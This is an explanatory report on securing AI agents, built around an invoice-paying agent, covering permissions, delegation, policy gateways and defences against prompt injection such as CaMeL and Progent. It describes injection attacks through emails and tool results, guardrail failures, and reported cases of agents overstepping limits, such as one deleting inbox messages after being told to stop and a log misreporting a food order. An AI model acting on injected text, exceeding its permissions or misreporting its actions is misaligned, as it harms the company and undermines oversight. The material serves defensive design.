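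With an agent, the more immediate danger is that an outsider deceives it. If the invoice agent could both edit supplier records and pay invoices, one email falsely saying that a supplier had changed banks could lead it to update the account number and then pay the attacker. The loss could also far exceed the agent's $500 payment limit, because that limit doesn't apply to payments that staff approve using the altered record. If the supplier later sent a genuine invoice for $20,000, an accountant would find it correct and release the money to the attacker's account.

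If the agent can't edit bank details, the attacker has to fool a member of staff as well, because the agent can only pass the request to staff, who can phone the supplier on the number already on file.

A company might try to divide the duties between two agents instead. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend separating roles such as coordinating ("Orchestrator"), reading ("Reader") and acting ("Actuator"). But Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that having one agent review another's action gives weaker protection than having one person review another's. Agents trained on similar data are likely to miss the same problems and may be manipulated by the same malicious text.

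If two reviewers each miss 5% of false requests and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about one false request in 400 (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). If they always miss the same requests, one in 20 will get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Two similar agents probably fall between these extremes.

Dividing access between agents can still help, even where having several agents judge an action does not. An agent that edits supplier records but never receives outside email is harder for an attacker to reach, provided that the agent reading the email doesn't simply forward the attacker's text. The six agencies would let several agents approve moderate-risk actions and would add a person for high-risk ones. Gekker and colleagues advise against relying on review by agents as a main safeguard. Under either approach, a person would decide on changes to bank details.

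### The confused deputy

An attacker may be able to misuse a trusted agent to perform actions that the attacker has no authority to perform, a pattern the agencies call a "confused deputy". In their procurement scenario, described earlier, the attacker works through a hijacked tool and sends the agent carefully worded requests for actions that an ordinary user could not perform.

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article about a "nearly true" episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had the right to write to files there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file,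 but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

The compiler needed its own rights to save the statistics and the user's rights to save the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write to the billing file because it checked only whether the compiler had permission to make it.

Hardy proposed capabilities as the remedy. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, not just its name. He had no ticket for the billing file, so the attempt would have failed.

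A company can apply the same idea to agents by making each request carry the requester's authority as well as the agent's. If the hijacked tool in the procurement scenario had permission only to look up delivery dates, the payment system could refuse a payment that originated with it.

This remedy works less well against prompt injection. When an accountant asks an agent to process an invoice that contains malicious instructions, the request still comes from the accountant, so the agent can carry out the attacker's instructions with her authority. The possible damage then depends on what the agent is allowed to do for her, which is another reason to keep its permissions narrow.

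### Whose authority the agent uses

All of this checking requires the agent to have its own login, separate from those of the people it works for. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives authorisations a principal and describe it as the "unit of accountability". If the invoice agent logs in as the accountant, the logs will show her releasing hundreds of payments a day, and nobody will be able to tell which ones were hers. The company also won't be able to block the agent without locking her out.

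IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. A central register should list every agent with its permissions, and each identity should be tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. A named person is the safest choice, because somebody may have to decide quickly whether to shut the agent down. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors would refuse access to any agent missing from the register. They also warn against keys that several agents share or that never change, since anyone who steals one can pose as a trusted agent.

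The record of delegation should show who gave the agent each right and when that right ends. An entry might record that the head of accounts authorised the invoice agent to release payments of up to $500 until June 30. IMDA would also have the record show whether the agent was acting independently or on behalf of a particular user.

IMDA adds, as a rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who may approve payments of up to $200 could not set up an agent that approves payments of $500. Without this rule, employees could exceed their own limits by delegating to an agent.

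The rule is simple to apply when one person uses an agent, but many agents serve several people. Suppose the clerk shares an agent with an accountant who may approve up to $5,000. If the agent always has the accountant's limit, the clerk can use it to approve $5,000, which makes it a confused deputy. If it always has the clerk's limit, it is of little use to the accountant. It should apply the limit of whoever made the request, but IMDA points out that current authentication systems typically assume a single individual. An agent with memory may also read a confidential file for the accountant and later use the contents in an answer to the clerk.

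Even when people delegate only rights they hold, their combined grants can break segregation of duties. Suppose an employee who maintains supplier records gives the agent the right to edit bank details, and an accountant gives it the right to release payments. The agent now has a combination of rights that the company would refuse to any employee. Someone has to check the agent's permissions as a whole, not just each grant.

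Delegation becomes harder to control when an agent creates sub-agents to do parts of its work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, would require each agent to pass on only the rights that the sub-task needs. If P stands for a set of permissions, then

P(sub-agent) ⊂ P(agent) ⊆ P(person)

where ⊂ means that the sub-agent gets only some of the agent's rights, and ⊆ means that the agent gets no more than the person has. A sub-agent that looks up purchase orders for the invoice agent would get read access to those orders and no access to payments.

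This doesn't fully control how much money agents can release. If the invoice agent created ten sub-agents and gave each a daily limit of $100,000, together they could release $1 million a day, although none had a higher limit than its parent. To prevent this, the payment system would have to count all their payments against one shared limit.

An agent may also be capable of doing a job but poor at judging which other agents can be trusted with it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate permission that governs which rights an agent may pass on, with an outside check where necessary. The six agencies would let agents delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of every grant in the chain. IMDA is stricter and recommends that an agent's authority generally be non-transferable. An organisation following this default could give sub-agents their permissions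 from a central system instead of from the agent that created them.

### Risk tiers in practice

Some companies sort actions into risk tiers and give the agent a different level of authority in each. IMDA's framework includes an account by Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells software for automating office work. Dayos replaced its own system for handling internal IT requests with an agent built on its product. Before launch, it scored every type of request, or ticket, on three questions:

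- How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
- Can anyone undo the action?
- Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores put each type of ticket into one of three tiers:

| Share of tickets | Examples | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Acts without an engineer; the user confirms the result |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer approves it |
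| 10% | Security changes, permission changes, releases of new software | None |

A reviewer also audits a sample of the automated tickets every two weeks. Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence costs.

This is the company's own account of a product it sells, and it gives no error rates. The 60% figure measures how much work Dayos was willing to automate, not how well the agent did it. The scoring is also questionable because it treats access requests as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access granted by mistake, but the person who received it may already have copied confidential files. A password reset has a similar problem if an impostor requested it, because the impostor would be the one confirming the result.

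Tiers can also fail if the agent puts a ticket in the wrong one. The Dayos agent judges how urgent and complex each ticket is. If it mistook a security change for a routine access request, a rule that checked only the ticket's label would let the change proceed, but the attempt would still fail if the agent's login had no right to make security changes. The tier should therefore determine the permissions on each operation as well as the route a ticket takes.

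MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, grades whole agents, whereas Dayos grades tickets. It defines five levels based on factors such as what the agent may do, what data it sees and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to a review of the company's overall systems design, with testing where appropriate. By default, MSD also confines agents that come with vendors' software to that software, because the vendors may not have tested what happens when their agents act on other systems.

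Grading a whole agent helps a company decide how much scrutiny it needs, but a single grade can hide large differences between the agent's actions. The invoice agent poses little risk when it reads purchase orders but much more when it releases payments. A company could use the overall grade to decide who reviews the agent and still set permissions separately for each operation.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

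The invoice agent's permissions are fairly easy to list because most invoices need the same few operations. Suppose a supplier claims the company owes it $4,000, and the company asks an agent to find out why. The explanation could be in emails, delivery notes, a contract or a bank statement, and nobody knows beforehand which the agent will need.

Lawyers writing in the legal blog Data Protection Report in April 2026 argued that companies should still define an agent's workflows in advance, let it call only the software interfaces its designers have explicitly approved, and control its use of tools with ordinary code. They were responding to a security vendor's claims that agents have no fixed set of behaviours, may make calls outside any predefined workflow and decide at run time which tools to use. The lawyers accept that an agent's behaviour is dynamic, but argue that because a model's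 output is probabilistic, an agent will probably use a tool unsafely at some point if the model alone determines which tools run. Each additional tool also gives an attacker more ways to combine them. The lawyers compare their proposed controls to those on a modern airliner, which prevent the pilot from flying too steeply or too fast but leave room for judgement within those limits.

The argument for flexible permissions is that fixed ones don't suit work that varies. IMDA describes predefined, static permissions as a gap in current systems and says agents in complex settings need permissions that can change with context, risk and task. Gekker and colleagues make a similar point about access systems designed for people, who have stable roles and fairly predictable needs. To investigate the disputed $4,000 under fixed permissions, the agent would need constant access to every place the answer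 might be, for every supplier. Permissions set in advance can therefore give the agent more access than it needs for any one case.

Task-scoped permissions address this by giving the agent access for one task and withdrawing it afterwards. When the company opens the case, a permission system could issue a temporary credential that lets the agent read that supplier's records for two hours. Each database would check the credential at every request. If the company has 1,200 suppliers, the agent could see the records of only one. If it later needs a contract from another department, it would have to request a new permission.

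Tomašev and colleagues would use standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse, and temporary ones for high-stakes work, with a person's approval where appropriate. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving agents short-lived, task-specific identities rather than the full rights of the user who delegates to them. They add that this makes the logs more useful, because it links each action to a particular task.

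Expiry helps most against stolen credentials, because a thief can use a credential only while it is active, for example for two hours in a 30-day month. Expiry helps less against prompt injection, because the agent usually reads the malicious text during the task, when its permissions are active. In that case, the company's main protection is the limit to one supplier's records.

Checking permissions at every request also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a customer support agent whose system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the old approval and can still use sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. If the system had checked each request, it could have refused these actions as soon as someone withdrew the component's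 access.

Someone or something also has to determine how much access each task needs. If the model does this, an attacker who deceives it can make it request more access. Ordinary code is safer where it can make the determination, for example by reading the supplier's number from the case file and granting access to the matching records. A person could approve each request instead, but Gekker and colleagues warn that large numbers of requests lead to fatigue and rubber-stamping.

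Tomašev and colleagues would also give agents with a poor reputation lower transaction limits and closer oversight. They acknowledge that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. A thousand correct payments of $20 would be weak evidence that an agent should be trusted to make one of $20,000.

The evidence for task-scoped permissions is still limited. Tomašev and colleagues propose a design but do not test it. Gekker and colleagues, who interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society, report that permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance among priorities for AI security. They describe work on such frameworks as being at a fairly early stage and call for prototypes and a catalogue of how permissions fail in real deployments. Some of the co-authors disclose a commercial interest in the subject, including one who co-founded a start-up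 that makes oversight tools for agents.

The two positions are compatible for many tasks. A company can fix the maximum permissions an agent can ever have and the rules for granting access, then let the agent's permissions vary within those limits. Tomašev and colleagues recommend writing such rules as code, which the company can test before deployment. The agent investigating the $4,000 might be eligible to read any supplier's records, but have access to only one supplier's at a time and never be allowed to make payments. If it concluded that the company owed the money, it would draft the payment and an accountant would release it.

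The disagreement remains for general assistants that can operate a whole computer, because nobody can list their possible actions in enough detail to set a meaningful maximum. In its guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant of this type for personal use, IMDA advises companies to use several agents with narrow roles rather than a single agent with unrestricted access. It also advises against installing OpenClaw unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

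## Which controls still hold when the model errs or is deceived?

A company can tell an AI agent that pays invoices never to pay more than $500, or it can set the payment system to refuse larger payments. The two controls may give the same results while the model reads invoices correctly and nobody deceives it. If the model misreads an amount or follows a malicious email, the instruction fails because only the model applies it, but the payment system still refuses any payment over $500.

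The payment system's limit is a deterministic control, and the instruction is a model-dependent one. IMDA advises organisations to consider deterministic controls in place of instructions, especially for higher-risk actions. If an agent should not use a tool, the company can block the call at the tool. If the agent should follow steps in a fixed order, the company can build that order into the workflow. For example, the payment system could refuse to pay any invoice that has no matching purchase order, even if the model failed to check for one.

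IMDA accepts that model-dependent controls can work better where fixed rules can't easily define the risk, as with harmful content. For example, nobody could list every threatening sentence a payment reminder might contain, but a model that reads the draft might catch most of them.

Companies can use both kinds of control together. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in IMDA's case studies, built an agent that answers security questionnaires from a client's past answers and policies. Early versions gave inaccurate answers when they drew on expired documents. The company added a second model to criticise each draft and filtered documents by data such as version and expiry date, so that the agent received only current, relevant ones. Even if the second model overlooks a mistake, the agent can't cite an expired policy that the filter has removed.

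A deterministic filter can still be wrong. If somebody records the wrong expiry date, the filter will admit the expired document every time. But the mistake is repeatable, so a tester who finds it can correct it and confirm that the correction works.

### What each control relies on

Suppose the company wants to keep the invoice agent from changing suppliers' bank details. It could use any of these controls:

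| Control | How it would prevent the change | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Absent tool | The agent has no tool for editing supplier records | No other tool can reach those records |
| Access control in the target system | The supplier database refuses edits from the agent's login | The login has the right permissions, and the agent has no other login |
| Policy check on each call | Software between the agent and its tools refuses the request | Every call passes through the check, and its rules and facts are correct |
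| Sandbox | The agent runs in a sealed-off environment with no connection to the database | The seal holds, and its openings are safe |
| AI guardrail | A second model reads the request and flags it | The second model recognises the problem |
| Prompt instruction | The instructions tell the model not to edit bank details | The model follows them |

Leaving out a tool is simple, but it isn't enough if another tool can do the same job. For example, an agent that can run any database command doesn't need a separate tool to work with bank details.

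Access control in the supplier database doesn't depend on anything on the agent's side. Even if an attacker took over the model and all its tools, the database would reject the edit unless the attacker also found a more powerful login. But the database usually has little information about the request. It can identify the agent's login but may have no record of whether the supplier has an open invoice, whereas a policy check can combine facts from several systems.

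A sandbox limits which systems an agent can affect, but the invoice agent's sandbox must allow access to the payment system, and it doesn't separate good payments from bad ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, malicious text can still cause an agent to send out confidential data in a plausible message. Isolation is more useful for protecting systems that the agent doesn't need. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend isolating agents in environments without write access to logs.

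The evidence for AI guardrails is weaker. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) used AgentDojo to test three models built to detect prompt injection. AgentDojo simulates tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and some of the data contains malicious instructions. All three models were ineffective, with many false alarms and missed attacks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attacks got past at least 12 defences that depend on a model.

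Some models resist attack much better than others without any added defence. In the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an agent using GPT-4o and 6.8% against one using Claude Sonnet 4. Even the lower rate is about one attack in 15, and a company that relied on the model's own resistance would have to measure it again whenever it changed models.

An AI guardrail can still help with requests that every other control permits. A false invoice for $480 in a real supplier's name is within the payment limit, but the guardrail might flag its odd wording.

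### One payment through a policy check

Suppose the invoice agent receives a $460 invoice, number 8813, from a company called Hartley Supplies. A policy check would handle the payment like this:

1. The agent proposes the payment by outputting a structured request with the operation, the invoice number and the amount.
2. A gateway, which is ordinary software outside the model, intercepts the request. The gateway holds the password for the payment system and the agent doesn't, so the agent can't go round it.
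3. The gateway collects facts about the identity (the invoice agent, working for the accounts department), the action (releasing a payment), the resource (Hartley's supplier account) and the context (what the company has already paid on this invoice, to this supplier and today).
4. It compares these facts with the policy and allows the request, denies it or asks a person.
5. It logs the request, the facts, the rule it applied and the result, including any refusal.

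The result depends on the context as well as the request. Under the limits set earlier, of $500 per payment and $2,000 per supplier per week, the gateway might decide as follows:

| Request | Context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $460 | The supplier has received $1,200 this week | Allow, because the total would be $1,660 |
| Pay $460 | The supplier has received $1,700 this week | Ask a person, because the total would be $2,160 |
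| Pay $460 | The company has already paid this invoice | Deny |
| Pay $3,120 | Any | Ask a person, because the payment is over $500 |
| Change bank details | Any | Deny |

The gateway has to get these facts from a source the model can't alter. If the gateway took the weekly total from the agent's request, a model that had made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions could supply a false one, so the gateway should read the total from the payment records.

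The gateway also needs a rule for missing facts. Suppose a lookup of the payment records fails and the gateway treats the missing total as $0. It would then approve a payment it should have stopped. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes this confusion between a failed lookup and a confirmed zero as a common and costly failure. Song recommends withholding the action or passing it to a person, both in this case and when the policy service itself is down. Song illustrates the method with worked cases but doesn't test it in a controlled experiment. IMDA similarly advises denying an action by default if the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers it.

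Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, uses a check of this kind for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential specifying which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any that fall outside it and logs each step. The hardware also holds the salaries and account numbers. The agent works only with reference codes, so it has no salary data to reveal if someone deceives it.

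The maximum transfer is base salary plus a margin, so an error smaller than the margin could still go through. This description comes from the company itself and includes no test results.

### The reference monitor

In a 1972 security study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. It has to meet three requirements:

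- It is always invoked, so that no action can avoid the check.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

These requirements apply well to agents. A gateway isn't always invoked if the agent has a second route to the payment system, such as a stored password and a tool for running commands. Progent, the control system that Shi and colleagues built, has this weakness in its "proxy mode", which sits between an agent and its external tools. This mode requires no change to the agent's code, but it can't check tools built into the agent. Progent's "library mode" can check them, but it requires a few lines of new code.

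A check made only at start-up, like the one in the earlier customer support example, also fails this requirement, because every later action goes ahead without a new check. It can't enforce a weekly limit either, because it runs before the payments that count towards the limit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that a central policy service check each request.

Payments can exceed the limit even if the gateway checks every request, because requests can overlap. Suppose Hartley has received $1,500 this week and two requests for $460 each arrive at the same moment. Each check reads a total of $1,500 and allows its payment, since $1,960 is under the limit. Together the payments bring the total to $2,420. To prevent this, the gateway has to add each payment to the total as it approves it, before checking the next request.

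Protection from tampering has to cover the policy's rules, the facts the policy uses and the log. If the agent can write to the folder that holds the policy file, a deceived model could raise its own limit.

An AI guardrail can be well protected and always invoked, but no one can completely analyse the large language model behind it. A few pages of payment rules are much easier to check. The programming language also affects how easily a control can be checked. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises CaMeL, one of the designs described below, for using a form of Python, because some Python features make programs hard to analyse before they run.

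*APPA* (2026) describes a reference monitor that evaluates each proposed action before it has any effect, then checks the data a tool returns before the model receives it. When the monitor blocks something, it searches a set of registered policy changes for a permitted way to continue. It doesn't reverse effects on outside systems, such as a payment that has already been sent.

### Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

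A check on a $460 payment may confirm that the supplier is right, the invoice is open and the amount is under the limit. It usually can't show whether the agent is paying because an accountant asked it to or because of instructions in an email. Several designs deal with this by restricting what untrusted text can influence.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to achieve this, none of which gives complete protection:

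| Pattern | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The model can pick the wrong action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Malicious text can change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get a wrong answer about itself |
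| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | The second model can extract a false value |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Malicious text can change the content that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its final reply | It stops only some malicious instructions in the request |

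In one example of the map-reduce pattern, an agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to an accounts department. If one model reads all the files and can send email, a malicious file could contain instructions that make the model send other files to an attacker. If a separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice, a malicious file can at worst be misclassified as an invoice.

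Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten case studies, including a customer service chatbot and a software engineering agent, but do not measure how many tasks agents complete with each pattern. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They therefore chose patterns that make agents somewhat less general.

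Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, extends the dual LLM pattern by labelling data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose an accountant asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from Hartley Supplies. The planning model sees only her request and writes a short program that finds the email, has the second model extract the invoice details, looks up the supplier and releases the payment. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before each call.

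If the email contains a false account number, the second model may extract it, but the email can't add a step to a program that already exists. If the program tried to pay into that account, the policy could block the payment because the number came from an email and not from the supplier's record.

The invoice amount also comes from the email. A policy that rejected every value from an email would stop every payment, so the company would have to make an exception, perhaps for amounts that match the purchase order. If the order listed no price, a false amount under $500 could still go through.

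Such policies can also block legitimate work. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent finds Bob's email address in a message channel to send him a note about a meeting. The address may be correct, but it comes from untrusted messages, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the note.

In the CaMeLoT paper's tests, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 and included no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks. CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL by checking the whole program before it runs, completed 51. Both systems blocked another 17 tasks. On a further 22, both permitted the program but it didn't do what the user wanted, a problem that a better model would probably reduce. Kolluri and colleagues say that earlier deterministic designs, including CaMeL, reduce task completion by up to 30%.

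CaMeL's guarantees may also have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which implements some of CaMeL's policies in a programming language designed to track data flow, reports holes in CaMeL's defences. It also finds that some kinds of task can't be done unless developers relax the protections, and its language requires them to state each exception explicitly. The paper's tests cover only AgentDojo's banking tasks.

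*SPA* (2026) showed the drawback of data labels much more clearly. It tested an agent that makes its plan first, with and without labels. Without labels, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded, all in banking. With labels, none did, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The label check stopped about 53% of runs, typically because the agent had tried to use untrusted data in a protected tool. Most companies would probably reject that tradeoff for meeting notes, but a bank might accept it for large transfers, where one successful attack could cost more than all the lost work.

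### Giving the agent the rules

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, tried to reduce this drawback by telling the agent about the policies it has to satisfy. Their design, PRUDENTIA, builds on an earlier design, FIDES. Both designs label data as trusted or untrusted, and treat anything derived from a mix of the two as untrusted. They also record who may read each item. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

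The system hides untrusted text from the planning model until the model opens it. After that, the system treats every later decision as untrusted and requires a person's approval for consequential actions. PRUDENTIA puts the rules in the model's tool descriptions, so the model can avoid opening text it doesn't need. It can also ask a person to vouch for a document before opening it. If an email lists ten tasks, the person can vouch for the email once instead of approving each task.

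Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated how much deterministic controls reduce agents' usefulness. Those studies compared protected agents that got no human help with unprotected agents that could take any action, as if a person had approved every one. They consider the share of tasks an agent completes without needing approval a fairer measure. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without approval, FIDES completed 50.1%, and an agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%.

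They also used WASP, a test in which agents work on simulated websites that contain malicious posts. Depending on the model and the site, attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. No attack diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent. But the only tasks were upvoting a post and commenting on it, and the agent could do either without reading the untrusted text.

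PRUDENTIA's guarantee depends on correct labels and policies. It also assumes that the user and the tools are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover malicious instructions in a tool's own description.

### Writing a policy for each task

Progent gives the agent a list of permitted tool calls for each task rather than labeling data. The list includes the values each call may contain, and ordinary code then blocks any call that isn't on it. A language model writes the first list from the user's request, before it sees any untrusted data, and can propose changes as the task goes on.

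In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes adding the tools needed to do this. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the policy narrows to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The policy has no rule that permits sending email, so the code blocks the attempt.

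The policy-writing model could also fall for the malicious message and propose such a rule. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing new. Any expansion needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of proposed changes were expansions.

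On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another test of agents under attack, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. In both tests, Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every expansion of the policy automatically, to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

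Progent enforces its policies deterministically, but a model writes them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious text in a tool's results may cause an update to relax them. If updates were approved automatically, nothing would stop this. A company that wants the full guarantee has to refuse updates that expand permissions or have someone review them.

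Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules eliminated these failures. Progent doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as one that makes it give an accountant a false summary, and it can't yet control agents that click on parts of a screen.

The results with and without each design were:

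| Design and test | Successful attacks, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Data labels in *SPA*, AgentDojo | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| PRUDENTIA, WASP | 14.6–61.1% → 0% | 25.0–72.9% → 50.0–85.4% |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |

The models, tasks and attacks differed between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the designs. The results do suggest that how much a design limits an agent depends heavily on the task. Strict labels don't interfere when an agent only has to upvote a post, but they stop many tasks in which the agent has to find a value in someone else's text and act on it. A company should therefore measure how each design affects its own tasks before choosing one.

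### When a permitted action is wrong

One objection to all of these designs is that a policy checks a tool call but not its meaning, so it could still allow the $480 payment on the misread $48 invoice. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their controls can't guarantee safety against a model's inventions and misreadings. They argue that a successful policy check can replace human approval as a defence against attack, but not in general.

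Several permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one, such as when the invoice agent splits a large invoice into small payments. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, from the research firm Forrester, describes an agent that has permission to look up individual customers. It retrieves 200 records one at a time and compiles them into a database that no employee has permission to export.

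A policy can catch many such cases if it checks more facts. Forrester describes systems that tie each payment to an invoice number and allow only one payment per invoice, however many times the agent tries. These systems need no information about the agent's plan. The company could count customer records in the same way and require each invoice amount to match the purchase order. The misread $480 would then be rejected if the order was for $48.

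Some rules concern the whole sequence of actions. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe versions of a plan for a simulated security team. In one, the agent disconnected a computer before requesting approval, and in another it opened an incident ticket and never resolved it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which checks one call at a time, caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL wasn't designed to express, so the result doesn't show how often such failures occur. A per-call check that remembered earlier calls could have caught the early disconnection, but not the unresolved ticket, because there was no call to block.

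These replies work only when the company has something to compare the action with. If a standing order doesn't specify a price, no rule can detect that $480 should have been $48. Forrester also describes an agent asked to find the cheapest cloud provider that meets the company's requirements. The agent starts to give more weight to speed and recommends a provider that costs 40% more, though every step is within its permissions. Code could check the prices if the agent had to submit them in a standard form, but judging which providers meet the requirements may still take a person or an accurate model.

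### When nobody can fix the plan in advance

Forrester also objects to platforms that write the plan and leave the agent only to carry out approved steps. It argues that such a platform gains control by removing the ability that justified buying the agent. This approach works badly when the agent's value comes from finding steps that nobody scripted.

The objection also partly applies to designs in which the agent must finish its own plan before reading anything. An agent investigating a supplier's $4,000 claim against the company may find a delivery note that mentions a contract change, which may lead to an old email. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return.

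The company loses little by using a fixed sequence of steps for routine work. The invoice agent follows almost the same steps every time, and a fixed sequence makes its mistakes easier to find.

For investigations, the company can let the agent choose what to read and restrict only consequential actions. FIDES and PRUDENTIA do this by letting an agent choose to read untrusted text but then requiring approval to act on it. The agent looking into the $4,000 could follow the evidence through all of that supplier's records, but it should have no way to send messages outside the company during the investigation, because it could leak what it reads. Progent instead lets the list of permitted calls grow during a task if someone approves the addition.

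The objection is strongest when the agent has to take instructions from untrusted text, as when a user tells it to do whatever a customer's email asks. The agent can't do the job unless the email influences its actions, and labeling the email as untrusted doesn't show which requests are the customer's and which an attacker added. The company could have an employee vouch for each email, limit the agent to requests that are easy to reverse, or have its staff do the job instead.

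## When does human approval work as a control?

Many of the controls described so far leave the hardest cases to a person. The payment system holds every payment over $500 for an accountant, and Progent requires a person's approval before it expands what an agent may do. Both use an approval checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person approves the next action. An accountant can notice problems that no rule covers, such as a well-formed invoice for work the supplier never did, but the checkpoint prevents that loss only if she examines the invoice before approving it.

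Approval can work as a control if five conditions hold:

1. The agent can't proceed without the decision.
2. The reviewer can see what will happen and why.
3. The reviewer has the time and competence to judge it.
4. The reviewer can refuse without penalty.
5. The system executes exactly the action that the reviewer approved.

An agent told to ask first can still act without approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Such failures can be rare. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether agents ask when they should, a model acted without a required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. But at that rate, an agent handling 800 large invoices a month would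 pay two or three of them without the accountant's approval, so the payment system itself has to hold the money until the accountant approves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear, instead of showing reviewers long logs. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects. Such explanations help only if they are true. In one of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant used an agent to order food. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the cart held only two. The accountant should therefore see the supplier, amount and purchase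 order from the company's own records, alongside the agent's reasons.

Refusing also has to be as easy as approving. If the company judges the accountant by how fast she clears the queue, or makes her explain only her refusals, she will tend to approve. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring reviewers to write a justification whether they approve or refuse.

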